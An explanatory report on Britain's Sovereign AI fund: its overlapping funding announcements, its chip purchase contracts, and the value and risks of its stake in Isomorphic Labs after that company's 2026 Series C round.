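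The government still does not require a company to be British-owned. It says that every company the fund supports has its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or much of its staff in Britain, so any one of the four is enough. Isomorphic easily meets this test, as would many other foreign-owned companies. Some founders also have a wider idea of sovereignty. Agon has a second office in Berlin, and Constant says it is building systems "in Europe, for Europe".

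### Whether the sums are too small

In a September column for the technology news site diginomica, Stuart Lauchlan criticised the government for offering sums that were too small and re-announcing them too often. Events over the following months supported the second complaint. The Treasury announced the fund's £60 million on 24 October, the chancellor announced it again in the Budget, and within four weeks the Cabinet Office was using a figure more than twice as large.

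The government's announcements also overlapped in December. On 6 December it announced contracts worth £146.8 million for three British chip companies. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) included those contracts in a larger total, so adding the headline figures together would count some of the money twice. It also described this total as part of a £1.1 billion plan that combines public and private money. In the same few days the government announced £140 million for quantum computing companies, which is easy to confuse with the separate £140 million it had attributed to Sovereign AI in November.

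Announcing the same money more than once makes it harder for Parliament and the public to work out how much is new, especially when the fund does not disclose individual investments. The money is just as useful to the companies that receive it.

The complaint about size is also right if the fund's job is to finance large companies. Fractile raised more than £500 million in one round, as much as Sovereign AI's entire original budget. The extra £60 million would have paid for less than an eighth of that round.

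The usual reply is that money is not the fund's main advantage. Sovereign AI says on its home page that "any serious VC can write a cheque" but only the fund can add the powers of the state. On this view, a small fund can do a lot if it directs computing time, government contracts and official attention to the right companies.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), published in December, is the best evidence that contracts can matter more than investments. The government promised to buy hardware from OLIX, Fractile and a third company, Lumai, for its public supercomputers. This is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product before it reaches the market. The companies can use the promise to raise money and hire engineers, and the government gets hardware it can use.

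The three contracts average £49 million each, almost five times the top of the fund's usual range. The government expects them to create 450 jobs. Buying shares instead would have given the companies the cash but not their first large customer. Public purchases could also grow well beyond the fund's budget, because the government has committed £750 million to a new supercomputer that will combine several kinds of chip.

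But the contracts are weaker evidence for the fund than for government purchasing in general. The government mentioned earlier support from Sovereign AI for OLIX and Fractile but not for Lumai, so a company apparently does not need to sell shares to the fund to win a contract. The fund may have helped officials understand what OLIX and Fractile could offer, or the fund and the buyers may have separately chosen two of the most promising chip companies in Britain.

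The case for awarding computing time is strongest for very young companies. If a startup like Potential Sciences raised £15 million, the fund's maximum award of computing time, worth about £4.7 million, would add almost a third to its resources. But the fund can make few such awards, because demand far exceeded supply even after Sovereign AI doubled the amount available to startups.

Official attention is the hardest benefit to measure. It could help Agon sell its software to foreign armed forces, which may ask whether the British government trusts it. A chip company might also win commercial customers more easily once its hardware is running in a public supercomputer.

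These advantages help Isomorphic much less, because Alphabet backs it and it has no product comparable to a chip that the government could order in advance. The National Health Service could in principle promise to buy a successful new drug, but Isomorphic expects to license its medicines to other companies after early trials, and those companies would probably sell them.

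## The Series C round and the value of the public stake, November 2026

Isomorphic Labs announced a $5 billion Series C on 17 November 2026, more than twice the size of its Series B six months earlier. The round was $2 billion larger than the previous record for a biotechnology company, held by Altos Labs. Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, two American investment firms, co-led it. Andreessen Horowitz, another American venture firm, also invested, as did several new investors that the company did not name. Isomorphic said that Alphabet had again invested a significant amount and that every other existing investor, including Sovereign AI, had taken part. It did not say how much any of them had contributed.

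Greenoaks and Sequoia were buying shares for the first time, so they had more reason to push the price down than Thrive Capital, which already owned shares when it led the Series B. But Isomorphic said investors had offered more money than it wanted to take, which would have weakened Greenoaks and Sequoia's bargaining position.

Isomorphic plans to spend the money on improving IsoDDE, modelling new areas of biology and preparing its medicines for clinical trials. Dina reported that Hassabis also wants to move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including large biological medicines. The company is building what it calls global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering", but it did not say what this consists of or how much would be in Britain.

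### What is known of the valuation

Isomorphic did not disclose its valuation, and the available figures come from Bloomberg's sources, who spoke before the deal closed. In early October they described talks at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (2026). By 4 November they described a round of about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion, but warned that the details could change. The final size of the round matched their account, which makes the $50 billion valuation more believable, but nobody has confirmed it.

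The figures for May are even less reliable. The two outside estimates put the company at $10–12 billion and $15–20 billion. If these and the $50 billion are all post-money valuations, the company was worth 2.5 to 5 times as much in November as in May. The share price rose by less, because $5 billion of the new valuation was cash investors had just put in. The older shares were worth $45 billion, 2.25 to 4.5 times as much as in May.

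### What the public stake might be worth

The government has not published the size of either investment, so the example below is only an illustration. It assumes that:

- the fund invested £10 million in May, the top of its usual range, and either nothing or another £10 million in November;
- the company's post-money valuation was $10 billion, $15 billion or $20 billion in May and $50 billion in November;
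- all shares carry the same rights, and the company issued no others between the rounds, for instance to staff;
- the pound was worth $1.33 on both dates.

| | $10 billion in May | $15 billion in May | $20 billion in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share after the Series B | 0.133% | 0.089% | 0.067% |
| After the Series C, with no second investment | 0.120% | 0.080% | 0.060% |
| Value of that stake | £45 million | £30 million | £22.5 million |
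| After the Series C, with a second £10 million | 0.146% | 0.106% | 0.086% |
| Value of that stake | £55 million | £40 million | £32.5 million |
| Paper gain in either case | £35 million | £20 million | £12.5 million |

The Series C dilutes the older shares by a tenth, because the new shares make up $5 billion of a $50 billion company. In the middle column, the fund's holding falls from 0.089% to 0.080%, but its value triples. Keeping its percentage would have cost the fund about £3.3 million, so a second £10 million investment more than offsets the dilution.

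The second investment adds nothing to the paper gain, because the fund pays the current price for those shares, but it lowers the return per pound. In the middle column, the fund has tripled its money if it invested only in May and doubled it if it invested both times.

Other assumptions would change these figures considerably. If Bloomberg's $50 billion excluded the new money, the £10 million from May would be worth £33 million in the middle column. At a post-money valuation of $40 billion, the bottom of the October range, it would be worth £23 million. The gain is also proportional to the amount invested, so it would be a tenth as large if the fund put in only £1 million in May.

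Even the largest gain in the table is only 7% of the fund's original £500 million, but it would cover the complete loss of three £10 million investments.

### Turning the shares into money

The fund cannot spend a paper gain until it sells its shares. The simplest way to sell would be after a stock market listing. A £40 million stake is small enough to sell quickly in a company of Isomorphic's size, although early investors usually cannot sell until about six months after a listing. The fund could also sell if another company bought Isomorphic, or if Alphabet bought out the other shareholders.

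Alphabet will probably decide when any of this happens, because it almost certainly still controls Isomorphic. Its ties to Isomorphic's management also grew closer in August, when Hassabis announced he would become Alphabet's chief scientist while remaining Isomorphic's chief executive, according to 董.

Selling privately to another investor would be quicker, but many private companies restrict such sales, and buyers often want a discount because they too will have trouble selling. The discount might be small now, since more investors wanted to join the Series C than the company had room for. It would probably be much larger after a failed trial, when the fund might most want to sell.

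The stake could also be worth less than the valuation implies if the newest shares carry better rights than the fund's. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold cheaply. Later investors sometimes negotiate to be repaid before earlier ones. A headline valuation doesn't reflect these differences because it multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares.

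Isomorphic's announcements do not describe these rights, but a hypothetical sale shows how much they can matter. Suppose a buyer pays $5 billion for the whole company, a tenth of the reported valuation, and the May valuation was $15 billion.

| Who gets paid first | Fund invested £10 million in May only | Fund invested £10 million in both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: all shares rank equally | £3 million | £4 million |
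| Investors in all three outside rounds, in proportion to what they paid | £6.5 million | £13 million |
| Series C investors, ahead of everyone else | Nothing | £10 million |

In the last case the Series C investors take the entire $5 billion, and the shares the fund bought in May are worthless. A small shareholder can rarely stop later investors from getting such terms, but it can get them too by joining the later round. Preferences matter much less if the company does well. At a price of $100 billion, investors would normally give them up and take their percentage of the company. A listing also usually converts preferred shares into ordinary ones.

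The Private Ledger quotes Rebecca Paul, Isomorphic's head of drug design, as saying that bringing a drug to market can take more than a decade from the start of a project and cost up to $3 billion. The fund may be able to sell its stake before any Isomorphic drug wins approval, but the price would then depend on investors' expectations for unproven drugs.

The government pays interest while the fund holds its shares. In the middle column of the first table, shares bought in May for £10 million are worth £30 million, so the price could fall by 46% and the fund would still cover its cost and ten years of interest at 5%. If the fund also invested £10 million in November, it would not cover its total cost and interest if the price fell by more than about 19%.

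### The drug programmes and the first trial

None of Isomorphic's medicines had entered human trials when it raised the Series C. The company said it had positive preclinical results from its own cancer and immunology programmes and from work with its partners, but it published no data with the announcement. Hassabis told Bloomberg that more than 20 programmes were under way, up from the 17 reported earlier in the year. The count is a poor guide to how close any of them is to a trial, because a programme can be anything from an early search for molecules to a drug candidate almost ready for patients.

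The date of the first trial has become less certain. In November, six weeks before his end-of-2026 target, Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated date. He said the company was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027. According to *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, the submissions are for the company's first cancer programme.

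A trial could still begin soon after a regulator gives permission. But if the first one starts in 2027, it will be about two years later than the date Hassabis gave at Davos in 2025, though he later said he had misspoken. A year's delay matters less to the fund than whether the drug works, but it adds a year's interest and postpones the first real test of the valuation.

Hassabis's long-term aim is "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year". He presumably means designing that many, since the American regulator approves only about 50 new drugs in a typical year. If nine in ten still failed in human trials, 200 designs a year would lead to about 20 approvals, an extraordinary number for one company. At Paul's upper figure of $3 billion a drug, they would cost $60 billion, twelve times the Series C. Isomorphic would therefore have to make development far cheaper or get other companies to pay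 for much of it.

### The agreement with MSD

Two days after the funding announcement, Isomorphic signed a research agreement with the American drug company Merck, known as MSD outside the United States and Canada. The companies will look for small molecules that act on a single cancer target. Hart (2026) explains in *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* that MSD supplies data for IsoDDE and Isomorphic supplies the molecular designs. MSD then handles preclinical development, clinical trials, manufacturing and sales.

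Isomorphic gets an upfront payment, further payments if the work reaches agreed milestones, and royalties on sales. It can also pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. For example, if it paid enough to raise its royalty from a hypothetical 8% to a hypothetical 15%, it would earn an extra $70 million a year on a drug with annual sales of $1 billion. It would also lose more if the drug failed. The Series C makes it easier for Isomorphic to take that risk, and a successful drug would then be worth more to its shareholders, including the British government.

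The agreement with MSD gives Isomorphic a fourth large pharmaceutical partner and access to private data, which some scientists suspect is an important part of IsoDDE's advantage. The deal is modest evidence that the technology is good, because MSD has the expertise to judge it. But the companies did not disclose the upfront payment, so outsiders can't tell how much MSD was prepared to risk. Because of how the work is divided, Britain may get the molecular design while MSD, an American company, runs the trials and makes the drug.

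### Doubts about the valuation

Isomorphic raised its Series C while investors were becoming more selective about AI drug companies. Eluri (2026), in the industry newsletter *Milestone Monday*, reported that in investors' view, companies could no longer attract funding just by being labelled AI, and money was moving towards those with drugs already in clinical trials. Isomorphic has no drugs in trials, so it is an exception to the trend, as it was in May. Drug-discovery startups had raised a total of $23.2 billion in 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net. If that includes the Series C, Isomorphic's two rounds account for 31% of it.

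Some sceptics accept that IsoDDE predicts molecular structures well but doubt that this will produce many more successful medicines. The blogger Philipp Dubach expects AI to make drug development somewhat cheaper and faster, which he calls "an improvement, not a revolution". He finds it "plausible but unproven" that IsoDDE's better modelling of protein structure could also help researchers predict which drugs will work in patients.

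In November, Jaderberg said "Our hypothesis has been proven" and that preclinical data were helping Isomorphic prepare for clinical work, according to The Next Web's *Isomorphic Labs in talks to raise $5bn at a $50bn valuation* (2026). He also said the company was still in its "first innings". Both statements can be true if the hypothesis is that AI can design promising molecules quickly. Laboratory and animal tests can provide good evidence for that, but they cannot prove that the molecules will help patients, as many of them must to justify a $50 billion valuation.

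Jaderberg has also described IsoDDE's models as "profoundly different" from other efforts, but Scientific American reported that the company had no plans to reveal how they work. Sequoia and Greenoaks may have seen confidential results before they invested, so their decision is better evidence than the company's public statements. Even good venture investors, however, are often wrong about individual companies.

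Competition could also reduce the value of the shares. OpenAI released a model for the life sciences in 2026, and Chai Discovery, an AI drug-design company that OpenAI backs, raised $400 million in July. Isomorphic raised almost eighteen times as much in its two rounds that year, but a competitor with less money could still develop better medicines.

### Whether the first round needed public money

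The Series C is strong evidence that Isomorphic had no shortage of willing investors. They offered more than $5 billion only six months after the Series B, probably at a much higher share price. This does not prove that the company could have filled the Series B without the fund, because progress over the summer may have persuaded new investors. But Bloomberg had reported that Thrive and Alphabet were already in talks on a round of about the Series B's size, and without the fund's £10 million the Series B would still have raised $2.087 billion.

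The public contribution of £10 million would deserve only a little of the credit for attracting Sequoia and Greenoaks, even if the Series B paid for the work that drew them, as the fund's defenders could argue. If Isomorphic spread the Series B over five years, £10 million would cover about twelve days of its spending.

The case that public money made a difference is even weaker for the second investment. The round was oversubscribed, so each pound from the government probably replaced a pound from someone else. Isomorphic may have let the fund in because it wanted the British state as a shareholder, or the fund may have had a right to take part. The Companies Act normally gives existing shareholders the first right to buy new shares sold for cash, in proportion to what they own, but private companies can exclude that right.

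There is still a respectable commercial reason to invest again, since venture funds often put more money into their most promising companies. But the price was much higher by November. Even without further dilution, Isomorphic would have to be worth $500 billion, about twice the value of Novartis, for shares bought at a $50 billion valuation to rise tenfold.

Twelve days before the Series C, Sovereign AI announced its investment in Potential Sciences, a British company that simulates chemistry for drug design. That company's entire seed round raised an "eight-figure" sum, which could be as little as £10 million, or less than 0.3% of Isomorphic's round.
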